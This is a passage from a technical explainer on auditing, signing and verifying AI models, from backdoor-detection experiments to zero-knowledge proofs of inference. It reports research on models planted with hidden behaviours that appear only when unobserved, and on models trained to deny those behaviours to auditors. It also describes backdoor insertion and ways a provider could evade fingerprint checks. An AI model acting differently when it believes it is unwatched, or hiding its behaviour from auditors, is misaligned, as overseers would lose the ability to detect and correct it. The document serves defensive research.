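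Kane and colleagues also planted flaws such as flattery and laziness in five smaller models, designed to appear only when the instructions suggested that nobody was checking. Ten existing prompting techniques could not distinguish these models from clean controls, but the brief training could. It also distinguished the original Qwen3-14B from seven models that other researchers had built, although Kane and colleagues had chosen those seven partly because their hidden behaviour was clear.

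The inspector doesn't need to know the trigger, and examples of a related behaviour can be enough, but somebody still has to guess roughly what the model might do wrong. The method produces gaps between models rather than a verdict, so these experiments don't give a false-alarm rate for the base-rate calculation. Kane and colleagues have not yet compared it with other methods in a realistic audit.

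### Having auditors search for a planted flaw

In an auditing experiment, one group plants a flaw in a model and another group, or an AI agent, tries to identify it. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models from Llama 3.3 70B for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as opposing AI regulation or secretly favouring a country. They then trained the models not to admit the behaviour when asked.

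The auditor was an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could make ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right. The table gives the success rate when the agent could chat with the model and use one additional tool.

| Additional tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
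| None | 35.5% |
| Altering internal activity to make the model more honest | 22.3% |
| Summaries of conversations run by Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| A second AI model writes openings that the audited model must continue as its own reply | 51.6% |
| A second AI model sets up conversations in which the audited model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| A second AI model writes ordinary text for the audited model to continue | 58.0% |

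The best tools make the model write something other than its usual reply, where its training to deny hidden behaviour has less effect. Tools that read or alter the model's internal activity did worse, though some helped with the easier models. Petri's lower average slightly understates its usefulness, because it was better than plain chat at finding some behaviours. With Petri's summaries, the agent identified excessive deference to users in 41 of 64 investigations, compared with 17 without them. Auditors would benefit from using several tools.

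The 58.0% probably overstates how well this would work against a real attacker. Half of the models had learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and the best tool succeeded more than 80% of the time on those. The others had learned from demonstrations, which is closer to how data poisoning works. The tool helped much less with these models, and hardly at all when they had also received the stronger training to deny their behaviour. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* tested models secretly loyal to one person or group, and found that the loyalty evaded auditors that could only converse with the model.

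Every model in AuditBench had a hidden behaviour, so the success rates don't show how often the agent would wrongly report one in a clean model. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) describes an experiment in which the model may have no hidden behaviour. According to the auditor's instructions, a clean model asked about its secret goal in this set-up will still invent one. Invented goals tend to be generic and to change between answers, so the auditor looks for a specific goal that recurs.

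Newer tools for reading a model's internal activity may do better than those in AuditBench. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that agents given their tool's text descriptions of this activity outperformed other agents at investigating a deliberately misaligned model. As with nearly all of this evidence, the researchers had planted the flaw, and nobody had tried to hide it from the tool.

### Which tools could run on a phone

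Probes are the best candidates for running on a device because they need little computation. In a model the size of Llama-3.1-8B, the internal activity at one layer is a list of 4,096 numbers for each token. A probe needs about 4,096 multiplications to score that list, while the model needs about eight billion to process the token. A phone or robot that runs the model could easily run the probe too. The maker would have to build and test the probe for the exact version of the model on the device, since compression or further training changes the internal activity. The maker would also have to protect the probe, because an intruder who can alter the model can probably switch the probe off.

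Translating a model's internal activity into text takes much more computing resources than using probes, because the translator is itself a copy of the model. Data centres can practically run both, but most phones would struggle to run a second model of the same size alongside the first. A cloud assistant could be monitored with a translator, while an on-device model relied on probes.

A phone could calculate parameter statistics, but there would be little point, because comparing hashes reveals an altered file far more reliably.

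Trigger reconstruction, brief retraining and audits are jobs for the maker, or for an outside inspector who has the files, because they take hundreds or thousands of runs and sometimes a second model to direct the search. Each version also needs only one search. If a million phones have exactly the same file, one search covers all of them, provided that the maker scans the final compressed version and each phone can confirm that it is running that file.

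## Signing model files and checking them as they run

Phones already use digital signatures for apps, and signatures can also confirm that a phone has the model file its maker scanned and approved. Signing is more complicated for models because people often convert them after the maker signs them, and an attacker may be able to alter the copy in memory after the phone checks the file.

### Signing one model

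A model with seven billion 16-bit parameters takes up 14 gigabytes, usually split across several files. It also needs smaller files, such as the tokenizer, which divides text into tokens.

The maker's signing program computes a hash of every model file, lists the hashes in a document called a manifest, and signs the manifest with the maker's private key. Before loading the model, the device checks the signature with the maker's public key. It then hashes its own copies of the files and compares the results with the manifest. If a hash differs, a file is missing, or there is a file the manifest doesn't list, the device should refuse to load the model.

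SHA-256 is a widely used hash function. If one of the 112 billion bits changes, the chance that the hash stays the same is about 1 in 2²⁵⁶, or roughly 1 in 10⁷⁷. Nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash.

*An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a standard format for signing model files. OpenSSF is an industry foundation for open-source software security. The signature is a separate file, so signing works with any kind of model and leaves the model unchanged. One signature covers the whole set of files. CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, warns in *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) that signing the files separately makes it easier for files from different versions to end up together.

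CoSAI advises makers to sign a model as early as possible, because an insider could alter it between training and publication. It advises users to check the signature after downloading, and ideally again just before loading the model into memory.

Anyone who steals the maker's secret key can sign a harmful model. Sigstore, a public signing service, reduces this risk by replacing long-lived keys with short-lived certificates tied to a person's or company's login. It also records signatures in a public log that nobody can edit without being detected. A company that watches the log can spot a signature it did not make, though possibly only after some devices have installed the file. Google recommends Sigstore as the default and says the log prevents an attacker from secretly giving one user a different model from everyone else.

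### How often anyone checks

NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models* reports that the company has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025. Its worked example is DashCamNet, which detects vehicles and people in dashcam images. The user downloads the model, the signature and NVIDIA's certificate, then installs a checking tool and runs it. The model works just as well without the check, so little reminds users to do it. NVIDIA signs models just before publication, later than CoSAI recommends.

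Model-sharing sites can make signing easier for developers by signing models automatically when they are uploaded. OpenSSF describes a prototype that does this for Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets.

The available figures on other models are old and concern a different kind of signature, one on a repository's change history. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023) found such signatures in 132 of 63,182 Hugging Face repositories, or 0.21%. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) noted that Hugging Face did not publish its users' public keys, so the researchers had to rely on the site's own validity checks.

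The site has since grown to 2.9 million public models, according to *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026). Nobody seems to have published current figures on how many of them are signed or how often users check the signatures.

The manufacturer of a phone or robot can put the public key and the signature check into the software that loads the model, so that the check happens every time without relying on the owner. It is less certain that anyone checks the signature earlier, when the manufacturer's engineers download somebody else's model to build on.

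### When the signed file is not the one that runs

Many people who run models on their own machines use a compressed version that somebody else made. The original developer's signature doesn't cover that version. The person who compressed the model can sign the result, but their signature shows only where the file came from, not whether they tampered with the model.

A user could repeat the compression and compare hashes. Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, examined 198 of the most-downloaded repositories of GGUF models on Hugging Face and found that none recorded everything a user would need to do this. For 148, the original parameters and any calibration data were probably available, but there was no full record of the software build used for the compression.

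The build matters because computers can round the same calculation differently. For example, if a computer keeps three significant digits, rounding the product in 1.23 × 4.56 − 5.60 before subtracting gives 5.61 − 5.60 = 0.01, while rounding only at the end gives 0.0088. With default settings, two common types of processor produced different files in three of the four compression formats that Liu and Tsai compared.

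One compiler setting made the files identical in all four formats, with no measurable loss of quality in the model the researchers tested. They then tried to reproduce eight published files from four repositories. They matched seven exactly by using the right setting and the publisher's choice of format for each part of the model.

Without an exact match, an attacker can hide changes among the rounding differences. Liu and Tsai tried statistical checks on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and found that about two million small, randomly placed changes could pass as ordinary rounding. A few well-chosen changes could also pass. Liu and Tsai made the model complete "the opposite of hot is" with "hot" by slightly altering the numbers that represent a single token.

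A device maker can avoid most of this by doing the compression itself and signing the final file. If someone had designed the original model to misbehave only after compression, repeating the compression would not expose the problem, because the same steps would produce the same harmful file.

### Parts the signature has to cover

Because of attacks such as ShadowLogic, the maker has to sign the computational graph, the chat template and any code that prepares the model's input, as well as the parameters.

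Some newer models also have a memory, a large table of learned values. The model uses short sequences of tokens to look up entries, then mixes the stored values into its calculations. It needs only a few entries at a time, so a company can keep the table in cheaper storage than the rest of the model. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BADENGRAM* that this storage may also have weaker access controls, because people expect to update the table regularly.

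Researchers planted a backdoor in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open model with 176 billion parameters, by changing 0.019% of them. All the changes were in the part that connects the memory table to the main network, so a check of only the table or only the main network would have found nothing wrong. They trained two versions of the backdoor and tested each on a different set of harmful requests. With the trigger, the model complied with 47.8% of the requests in one set and 64.0% in the other. Without it, the rates were 0.9% and 0%.

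Fogel and colleagues also wrote a program that checks a model against a signed manifest before loading it. The program accepted the original Qwen model, rejected the altered one and identified the six groups of parameters they had changed. If the memory comes as a separate file, the manifest also has to include the version of the model it belongs to. Otherwise an attacker could combine a model with a memory file that the maker had signed for a different version.

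Fogel and colleagues acknowledge that the program will accept a model that was already malicious when its maker signed it, or a harmful model from an intruder who has taken over the signing system or the process that builds the files. Ordinary software has been compromised this way. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, intruders added malicious code to the company's network-management software before the company signed it, and thousands of customers installed updates with valid signatures.

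The program also misses anything that changes after the check.

### Between the check and the running model

Often, a computer's main processor hashes the model file to check it, then sends the model to a graphics processor (GPU), which runs it. Spoczynski and Melara (2025), in *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, explain that an attacker with access to the GPU's memory, or to the connection between the two processors, could alter the model after the check. Some systems save time by reusing the result of an earlier check, which gives the attacker more time to alter the model.

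The computer can close this gap by hashing the copy that is already in the GPU's memory, but hashing a large model can be slow. *Sentry* (Gan and Ghodsi, 2025) reports that an ordinary processor takes up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters. The usual method works through a file from start to finish, and each step needs the result of the one before, so it makes poor use of a GPU's ability to do thousands of calculations at once.

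A hash tree lets the GPU work on many parts of the model together. It divides the model into blocks and hashes each one separately, then hashes the results in pairs until only one hash, the root, is left. For four blocks,

root = H( H(H(b₁), H(b₂)), H(H(b₃), H(b₄)) )

where H is the hash function and the b's are the blocks. A change to any block changes the root, so the maker only has to sign the root.

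On their main test machine, Gan and Ghodsi's fastest version was 11 to 269 times as fast as the ordinary processor. The largest gain was for GPT2-XL with the SHA3 hash function. Gains were smaller with SHA-256 because many ordinary processors have special instructions for it. Hashing GPT2-XL took 54 megabytes of extra GPU memory, compared with 8.6 gigabytes for the model itself. Spoczynski and Melara report that their GPU method cuts the time for a 100-gigabyte model from minutes to seconds.

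Hashing this fast makes it practical to repeat the check while the model is in use, which could catch a bit flip in memory. At the best speed in Gan and Ghodsi's tests, hashing the 14-gigabyte model would take roughly 0.2 seconds. A check every 30 seconds, the interval in one of Spoczynski and Melara's examples, would then use less than 1% of the GPU's time. The model could still do harm before the next check. Hashing would also take longer on a phone, whose processor is much less powerful than the workstation and data-centre GPUs in these tests.

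A slower device could check a few blocks at a time. The 14-gigabyte model has about 1.7 million blocks if each is 8,192 bytes, the size Gan and Ghodsi used. To check one, the device hashes it, combines the result with 21 stored hashes (one for each level of the tree), and compares the final hash with the signed root.

Checking a random sample works well only if the attacker has changed many blocks. If m of the N blocks have changed and the device checks k of them, the chance of catching the attacker lies between

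1 − e^(−km/N) and km/N

which is a standard result that Liu and Tsai apply to partial checks of compressed models. If 1,000 blocks have changed, checking about 5,100 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If the attacker has flipped a single bit, the same check has a 0.3% chance. A device that works through all the blocks in turn will eventually find a lasting change, but it could miss one that the attacker reverses in time.

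These checks also work only if no one has tampered with the program that performs them. Gan and Ghodsi assume that the user's system is secure, but an intruder with administrator rights could replace their program with one that always reports success.

### Why encrypted memory can still be corrupted

Some hardware encrypts the model in memory, mainly to stop people from copying it. *TESSERA* (Naskar, 2026) showed why this is needed on a Jetson AGX Xavier, a small computer for robots and similar machines. Its main processor and its AI accelerator share the same memory. A program with administrator rights could read every parameter of three models without exploiting any flaw.

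Tessera is a design for a circuit that decrypts a model's parameters only as they enter the accelerator. Naskar calculates from measurements of existing hardware that the circuit would keep about 98% of the memory's speed, but nobody has built it.

The encryption hides the parameters but does not protect them from changes. The circuit combines each bit P of the model with a bit K from a secret stream, using an operation called XOR, which gives 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match:

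C = P ⊕ K

Combining C with K again recovers P, so flipping a bit of C flips the same bit of the recovered P. The attacker needs neither the key nor the parameter's value. Flipping a parameter's highest exponent bit is therefore as damaging in encrypted memory as in ordinary memory, provided the attacker knows where the parameter is. Naskar calls this a security-critical gap and makes closing it the top priority before production.

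The remedy is a message authentication code, a short tag that the hardware computes from a piece of data and a secret key. An attacker who changes the data cannot work out the new tag without the key. Tessera handles memory in 64-byte pieces, so the 14-gigabyte model would need about 220 million tags. At a typical 16 bytes each, they would take up 3.5 gigabytes, far too much to keep on the chip. Naskar suggests using a hash tree, so that only its root has to stay inside protected hardware. The accelerator would stop if a tag did not match. Naskar has not yet worked out how much these checks would slow the design, so the 98% figure does not account for them.

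### Starting from software an intruder cannot replace

An intruder who replaces the software that checks the model can get any model accepted. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. The manufacturer puts a small startup program in a part of the chip that nobody can rewrite, along with a public key or its hash. When the device is switched on, each program checks the next before running it:

1. The startup program checks the signature on the bootloader, which prepares the device to start its operating system.
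2. The bootloader checks the operating system.
3. The operating system checks the program that loads the model.
4. That program checks the model's manifest and files.

Secure boot normally covers only the first two steps, so the manufacturer must extend the checks to the model. The device also needs a protected record of the oldest version it may accept. Otherwise an attacker could reinstall an old model or program with a valid signature and a known flaw.

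A mistake in the startup program is especially serious because the manufacturer cannot rewrite it either. In 2019, a researcher published checkm8, an attack on the startup program in iPhones from the 4S to the X. Apple could fix the flaw only in new chips. However, the attack required connecting a cable to the phone, and its effects did not survive a restart.

Once the device is running, isolated hardware can protect the checks. Many phones keep their most sensitive keys in a small separate processor, designed so that even someone who controls the main operating system cannot read them. Intel's TDX prevents the software managing a server from reading or changing a virtual machine's memory. Spoczynski and Melara want to run their hashing inside this protection, but protecting the hashing done on the GPU requires another Intel feature that was not yet available when they wrote.

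### Proving to someone else what a device has loaded

Secure boot can stop a device from running unapproved software, but it gives nobody else any evidence of this. Attestation provides that evidence. As each component loads, the hardware adds its hash to a running record:

new record = H(old record, hash of the component)

Software can add to the record but cannot set it to a chosen value, so the final value depends on every component loaded and their order.

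A manufacturer could use this to check a robot before sending it commands. Its server sends the robot a random number it has not used before. The robot's protected hardware signs the record and the random number together with a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature against a certificate from the chip's maker and compares the record with the approved value. It also checks that the random number matches the one it sent, which prevents an intruder from reusing an old signed record.

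An attestation covers only what the designers chose to measure. If they measured the operating system but not the model, a robot with an altered model would pass. The attestation also describes the components as they were when loaded, so it would not reveal a later change in memory.

Apple's Private Cloud Compute, announced in 2024, lets an iPhone use attestation to check a server's software. When a request is too demanding for the model on the iPhone, the phone can send it to Apple's data centres. Apple publishes hashes of the servers' software in a public log and lets outside researchers inspect the software. The iPhone encrypts the request so that only servers whose attested software appears in the log can decrypt it. An intruder who altered a server's software would have to put the altered version in the public log, or the server would receive no new requests.

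Attestation works only while the hardware's signing keys stay secret. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, an attack on server processors from Intel and AMD. They built a device for less than $1,000 that sits between the processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. The same data at the same address always produced the same encrypted result, and the researchers used these repetitions to recover keys for signing attestations. They could then produce valid attestations for software that had no hardware protection.

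TEE.fail did not target Apple's servers, and it requires an attacker to open the machine and control its operating system. Intel and AMD don't promise protection against this kind of physical attack. That exclusion is reasonable for a guarded data centre, but less so for a robot or a car, because a thief or an owner who wants to bypass its restrictions can take it apart in private.

### Signatures that have to last for decades

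A car or an industrial robot may stay in use for 20 years or more, and the public key in its startup program may be impossible to replace. If somebody learns to forge signatures for that key, the device will accept an altered model with a new manifest that contains matching hashes.

RSA, one of the oldest signature methods still in use, relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The public key contains a number n = p × q, where p and q are large prime numbers, and anyone who finds p and q can work out the secret key. Keys of 1,024 bits were once common. NIST has disallowed them for new signatures since the end of 2013, but old equipment may still use them.

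In November 2026, Google DeepMind announced that its AI agents, guided by human experts, had found two weaknesses in 1024-bit RSA within weeks. One makes it possible to bypass older protections on digital signatures, and the other concerns factoring such keys in bulk. In September, PostQuantum.com had reported that Claude had been used to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit number. New devices normally have longer keys, so the immediate concern is older equipment.

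A large enough quantum computer could break the longer keys too, which is why standards bodies are choosing replacements for RSA. New methods carry their own risk, because fewer people have tried to break them. HAWK, a candidate for a US standard, had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack that effectively halves its key strength. Halving the strength of a 128-bit key, for example, would cut the work of breaking it from 2¹²⁸ steps to 2⁶⁴. Claude Mythos Preview found the attack while working with one researcher, in 60 hours and for about $100,000.

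HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day. Nobody had deployed it, so no devices were at risk. But a manufacturer that had built it permanently into a chip could not easily have removed it.

Manufacturers can prepare for such surprises by building in two public keys for unrelated signature methods and requiring a valid signature from both, so that an attacker would have to break both methods. One of them could rely only on hash functions, which the device already relies on to check the model's files. NIST has approved several such methods. Their signatures can be as large as 50 kilobytes, which is a lot for a short message but negligible beside a 14-gigabyte model.

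## Verifying a model that runs on someone else's machine

A phone that sends a request to a cloud model receives only an answer. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) lists ways the company running the model could save money without the customer noticing: it could use a smaller model, skip layers, drop part of the conversation or reuse its answer to a similar request. An intruder in the data centre could also swap in a model with a backdoor. Attestation would reveal this if the phone's maker trusts the server's hardware, and researchers have looked for checks that don't depend on that trust.

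### Inputs chosen to reveal a change

A road-sign model might rate a blurred sign as 50.1% likely to mean 50 km/h and 49.9% likely to mean 80 km/h. A tiny change to the model's parameters could reverse that answer, though it would hardly affect how the model rates a clear picture. A fingerprint is an input like the blurred sign, whose answer is likely to change if the model does.

The model's owner uses the original model to find inputs that can serve as fingerprints, and records its answers to them. Later, the owner sends the same inputs to the cloud service as a black-box test and compares the answers. *A Survey of Fragile Model Watermarking* (Gao, Cheng and Yin, 2024) traces the idea to 2019 work by He and colleagues, which adapted the methods attackers use to find inputs that fool a model. PublicCheck, published in 2023, uses an image-generating model to produce pictures close to the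 border between two answers.

A dishonest provider can keep a copy of the original model and use it to answer any fingerprint it recognises, while giving everyone else the altered model's answers. *The Fingerprinting Paradox* (Hoque, Riya and colleagues, 2026) showed that the properties that make fingerprints useful also help the provider recognise them.

### Why sensitive queries are easy to recognise

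Hoque and colleagues consider a range of possible alterations to a model, each with some probability. The sensitivity of an input is the probability that an alteration drawn from this range changes the model's answer to it. Let F be the average sensitivity of fingerprints and G that of ordinary inputs. The excess sensitivity is

D = F − G

A detector's balanced accuracy is the average of two rates: the share of fingerprints it flags and the share of ordinary inputs it lets through. Guessing scores ½. The theorem is that, when D is positive, the best possible detector has a balanced accuracy of at least (1 + D)/2. A simple detector is enough to prove it:

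1. The provider draws an altered model at random from the same range.
2. It runs each query through the original and the altered model, and flags the query if the answers differ.
3. By the definition of sensitivity, it flags a fingerprint with probability F and an ordinary input with probability G.
4. Its balanced accuracy is therefore (F + (1 − G))/2 = (1 + D)/2, and the best detector must do at least as well.

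The provider does not need to know any of the owner's secret fingerprints. For SDBF, the most sensitive of the five fingerprinting methods in the study, F was 0.494 and G was 0.071, so D was 0.423, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of at least 71%.

In tests by Hoque and colleagues, real detectors did far better than the guarantee. The tests covered the five methods on three model architectures and three image datasets, including one of road signs. The researchers trained classifiers to recognise fingerprints from the model's outputs and internal activity and, for PublicCheck, from features of the image itself. This detection requires only one run of the model per query. They measured success by AUC, the probability that the detector scores a random fingerprint as more suspicious than a random ordinary input. When the provider knew which method the owner used, the average AUC was at least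 0.989 for every method.

Excess sensitivity explains only part of this. For the SSF method, D was 0.059, which guarantees a balanced accuracy of 52.9%, yet the detector caught 99.8% of SSF's fingerprints. Hoque and colleagues attribute much of the detectors' success to traces each method leaves when it generates pictures. A better generator might remove those traces, but the theorem's limit would still apply.

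### What recognition does to the number of queries

Suppose each fingerprint has a 0.4 chance of exposing an alteration. Five of them will expose it with probability

1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92

If the provider recognises 98% of the fingerprints and uses the original model to answer them, each fingerprint has only a 0.4 × 0.02 = 0.008 chance of exposing the alteration. The owner then needs about 318 fingerprints for the same 92% chance of detecting it.

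This calculation assumes that the fingerprints the provider misses are as sensitive as the rest. In the experiments they were less sensitive, so filtering weakened the check more than calculated. The table shows the average number of queries needed to see ten changed answers, based on the measured rates.

| Queries | Share the provider recognises | Queries needed without filtering | Queries needed with filtering |
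|---|---|---|---|
| IBSF | 99.9% | 22 | 61,400 |
| SDBF | 100% | 20 | at least 450,000 |
| SSF | 99.8% | 77 | 96,400 |
| PublicCheck | 98.1% | 34 | 2,602 |
| MiSentry | 96.1% | 48 | 1,651 |
| Ordinary pictures | 1.2% (false alarms) | 141 | 143 |

Once the provider filters out fingerprints, ordinary pictures work better for the owner than any of the five methods. Keeping the method secret helps somewhat. A detector trained on the other four methods caught only 54% of PublicCheck's fingerprints and 66% of MiSentry's, but at least 98% of those from each of the other three methods. Hoque and colleagues also designed fingerprints that look more like ordinary pictures. These were harder to recognise, but altering the model changed its answer on only 7.2% of them, about the same as for ordinary pictures.

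However, ordinary pictures are a weak test for careful tampering. When the researchers slightly retrained only the model's last layer, 0.24% of its answers to ordinary pictures changed. By the rule of three, the owner would need about 1,250 queries for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change. No practical number of queries would expose the signature-based backdoor that Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues designed.

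The study covered image classifiers that return only a label. It did not test the fingerprints that exist for language models. A real provider could also check when queries arrive and which account sends them, but these detectors did not use that information.

### Comparing what two language models write

A language model usually chooses each token partly at random, so two runs of the same model can give different answers to the same question. The owner can therefore send the same questions many times to both the cloud service and a trusted copy of the model, then compare how often each answer appears.

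Suppose the real model answers "yes" to some question 70% of the time and a cheaper substitute does so 60% of the time. Let p be the real model's rate and q the rate at the cloud service. For a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the substitution, the number of answers needed is roughly

n = (1.645 × (√(p(1 − p)) + √(q(1 − q))) / (p − q))²

which is about 240. But if the provider sends only 5% of requests to the substitute, the service's rate falls only from 70% to 69.5%, and the owner needs about 91,000 answers. Song similarly warns that customers cannot detect occasional substitution from the text alone. The owner also has to spread the test over many questions, since a provider would easily notice one question repeated hundreds of times.

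This can reveal a provider that routinely serves a cheaper model, but it is unlikely to catch an intruder who alters only the answers sent to one person.

### Repeating a sample of the answers

Someone who has the model can check individual answers by running it again. But machines that haven't been tampered with can still round numbers differently, as they do when compressing a model. The order of addition can also change the result: with three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1,000, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1,010. Graphics processors add numbers in different orders depending on the hardware and on how many requests they process together. Solberg (2026) notes in *Sable* that one changed token then affects every later token. Because of such differences, *VeriLLM* (2025) treats exact checking across different machines as infeasible.

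The checker can allow for rounding by comparing the model's internal activity instead of its final text. With *TOPLOC*, the provider keeps a compact record of this activity, using 258 bytes for every 32 tokens the model writes. The checker runs the model on the finished answer and compares the resulting activity with the record, allowing for small differences. This is faster than producing the answer because the model can process finished tokens together instead of one at a time. In tests, *TOPLOC* detected changes to prompts and numerical precision without errors, even across different types of graphics processor.

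Sampling works much better here than in the statistical comparison. If a provider substitutes 5% of answers, checking 59 at random gives a 95% chance of catching at least one substitute, as long as the checker chooses which to check after the provider has answered. The same sample would almost certainly miss an attack that changes only one answer in a million.

The checker needs the parameters, the full text the model received, and the seed (the number that determines the model's random choices). The maker of a phone assistant has the parameters and could check a company it pays to run its model. Song points out that a customer of a closed model has none of these, so the phone's owner can't check the maker this way.

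Another option is to have several providers do the same work. If two disagree, a referee finds the first step where their calculations differ and repeats only that step. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains that this method needs only one honest provider, but different machines must produce identical results when they run the same calculation correctly. Repeating the work also multiplies the cost. *VeriLLM* adds that if cheating is rare, paid checkers have little reason to check anything, since they can approve every result and still get paid.

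### Proving that a model produced an answer

A zero-knowledge proof lets the phone check an answer without the parameters and without repeating the calculation. The process has four steps:

1. **Commit.** The model's maker publishes a commitment, a short value that fixes every parameter. It can be the root of a hash tree.
2. **Compute.** The provider runs the model on the request.
3. **Prove.** The provider produces a proof that the committed parameters and the request lead to this answer.
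4. **Verify.** The phone checks the proof against the commitment, the request and the answer.

"Zero-knowledge" means that the proof reveals nothing else about the parameters.

Most of a language model's work is multiplying tables of numbers, and each entry in the result is a long sum. Many systems prove these sums with a method called sumcheck. Suppose the provider claims that four numbers add up to 10:

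g(0,0) = 3, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 4, g(1,1) = 2

The provider first sends the formula s(x) = g(x,0) + g(x,1) = 4 + 2x. The verifier checks that s(0) + s(1) = 4 + 6 = 10, then picks a random x, such as 5. Extending g in straight lines beyond 0 and 1 gives g(5,0) = 8 and g(5,1) = 6. The provider must now show that these add up to s(5) = 14, so one round has reduced a claim about four numbers to a claim about two. A second round reduces it to a claim about a single value, which the verifier checks against the commitment.

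A provider that claimed a total of 11 would have to send a different formula for s. Two different straight lines agree at no more than one value of x, and the verifier chooses x from an enormous range. The false total therefore almost certainly leads to another false claim, and eventually to a value that doesn't match the commitment. Each round halves the number of terms, so a sum of a billion terms takes about 30 rounds. In practice, the provider usually computes the random choices by hashing what it has already sent, so the verifier doesn't have to reply after each round.

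Xia and colleagues explain that, for model operations other than sums, the system stores every valid pair of input and output in a table and proves that each pair the provider used is in that table.

The arithmetic uses whole numbers that wrap around at a large prime. Solberg had to prove a limit on the quantities in each step, because otherwise a provider could make certain changes to the calculation and still pass. The model must also work in whole numbers, with exact rules for rounding. The provider has to serve this whole-number version to its customers, because a proof about it does not verify the ordinary model.

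Like a valid signature, a valid proof doesn't rule out a backdoor in the approved model or a prompt injection in the request.

### How long the proofs take

Proving large-model inference has become much faster. *DiFR* (2025) gives a figure of 2,646 seconds per token for one general-purpose system on a model with seven billion parameters. By November 2026, FlashProve could prove about 111 tokens a second on a model with 400 billion parameters. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents FlashProve as a way to detect when a model has been secretly replaced, including by an attacker.

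The table shows published results converted to seconds per token. Hardware, text length and security level vary between results, so small differences mean little. DeepProve, which proves whole replies, and *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) used ordinary processors, while zkLLM, Sable and FlashProve each used one graphics processor.

| System | Model | Text proved | Seconds per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2, 13 billion parameters | 2,048 tokens | 0.39 |
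| General-purpose system in *DiFR* (2025) | Llama-2, 7 billion | not stated | 2,646 |
| *Bits Under ZK-LLM* (2026) | GPT-2 Large, 0.8 billion | 16 tokens | 33 |
| DeepProve (2026) | Gemma 3, 0.27 billion | whole reply | 0.7–0.9 |
| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens | 0.023 |
| FlashProve (2026) | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | 1,024 tokens, in batches of 24 | 0.009 |

Llama 4 Maverick uses only about 16 billion of its parameters for any one token, which partly explains FlashProve's speed.

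Generating a proof still takes much longer than running the model. Sable takes 41 to 50 times as long to prove tokens as to compute them, and FlashProve takes 71 to 93 times as long as an ordinary system needs to read the same text. A Sable proof of 4,096 tokens takes 92.5 seconds and costs 6.4 cents at public prices. A phone could reasonably require a proof before a large payment, but a robot couldn't wait that long before each movement. Proving one random request in 1,000 would add only about 5% to the provider's computing, but it would rarely catch an attack on a single person.

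The proofs are also large. Sable's proof for 4,096 tokens is 134.8 mebibytes and takes 19 seconds to check on one processor core, so Solberg recommends Sable for auditors. Sable isn't zero-knowledge, and somebody could work out the model's parameters after about 19,000 proofs, which rules it out for closed models. FlashProve's proofs hide the parameters and are much smaller, at about 18.8 megabytes.

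Proofs also differ in what they cover. Sable covers the whole reply, including the random choices and the point where the model stops. A FlashProve proof checks one token by default. FlashProve can check every token of a reply by a looser standard, but it does not check the random choices or detect that somebody has cut a reply short. A shortened reply from an assistant could be missing a warning or a condition.

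Using whole numbers also changes the model. The most likely next token in Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B matched the ordinary model's 86.3% of the time. The effect on finished tasks was smaller, with two newer Qwen models losing no more than 1.6 percentage points on a test of general knowledge.

### Proving only part of the calculation

A provider can save a lot of work by proving only a few randomly chosen parts of the calculation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) has the provider commit to all intermediate values, then reveal only those along random paths from the answer back to the request. On a seven-billion-parameter Llama-2 model, committing took 5.8 milliseconds, while a full zkLLM proof took 388 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) describes a method for proving randomly chosen layers and reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter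 model.

FlashProve-Next uses this approach to check the ordinary model customers use, so the provider doesn't need a whole-number version. By default, it makes 105 random checks in each of three groups. If half the parts in a group are wrong, the chance that the checks miss them all is about 1 in 2¹⁰⁵, which is low enough to protect against a provider that retries an enormous number of times.

However, the default guarantee allows just under half of the calculation, or just under half of the reply's tokens, to be wrong. Song chose these limits to catch a provider that substitutes a cheaper model, and explicitly excludes small changes to the output. An intruder who changed one digit of an account number could therefore go undetected. Partial proofs are useful for enforcing a contract with a provider, but they are a poor defence for a device that acts on every word of the reply.

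### Proving how a model was trained

A proof of inference assumes that someone has already approved the model's parameters. A proof of training is meant to show where those parameters came from, for instance from training on a declared dataset. This could rule out secretly added data, but not poisoned documents already in that dataset.

Jia and colleagues proposed proof-of-learning, a method that takes little computation, in 2021. The trainer saves copies of the model during training and records the data used between them. A verifier repeats some of the steps and checks that each leads from one saved copy to roughly the next, since rounding again prevents an exact match.

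A determined attacker can exploit that tolerance to forge a proof-of-learning, so the proof is weak evidence that a model was trained honestly. In 2022, Rui Zhang and colleagues showed how to create a false training history for a finished model. They made up the intermediate copies of the model, then adjusted the data slightly until a training step from one copy landed close enough to the next. This took much less computation than honest training. In 2023, Fang and colleagues found attacks that needed even less computation and worked under a wider range of verification settings.

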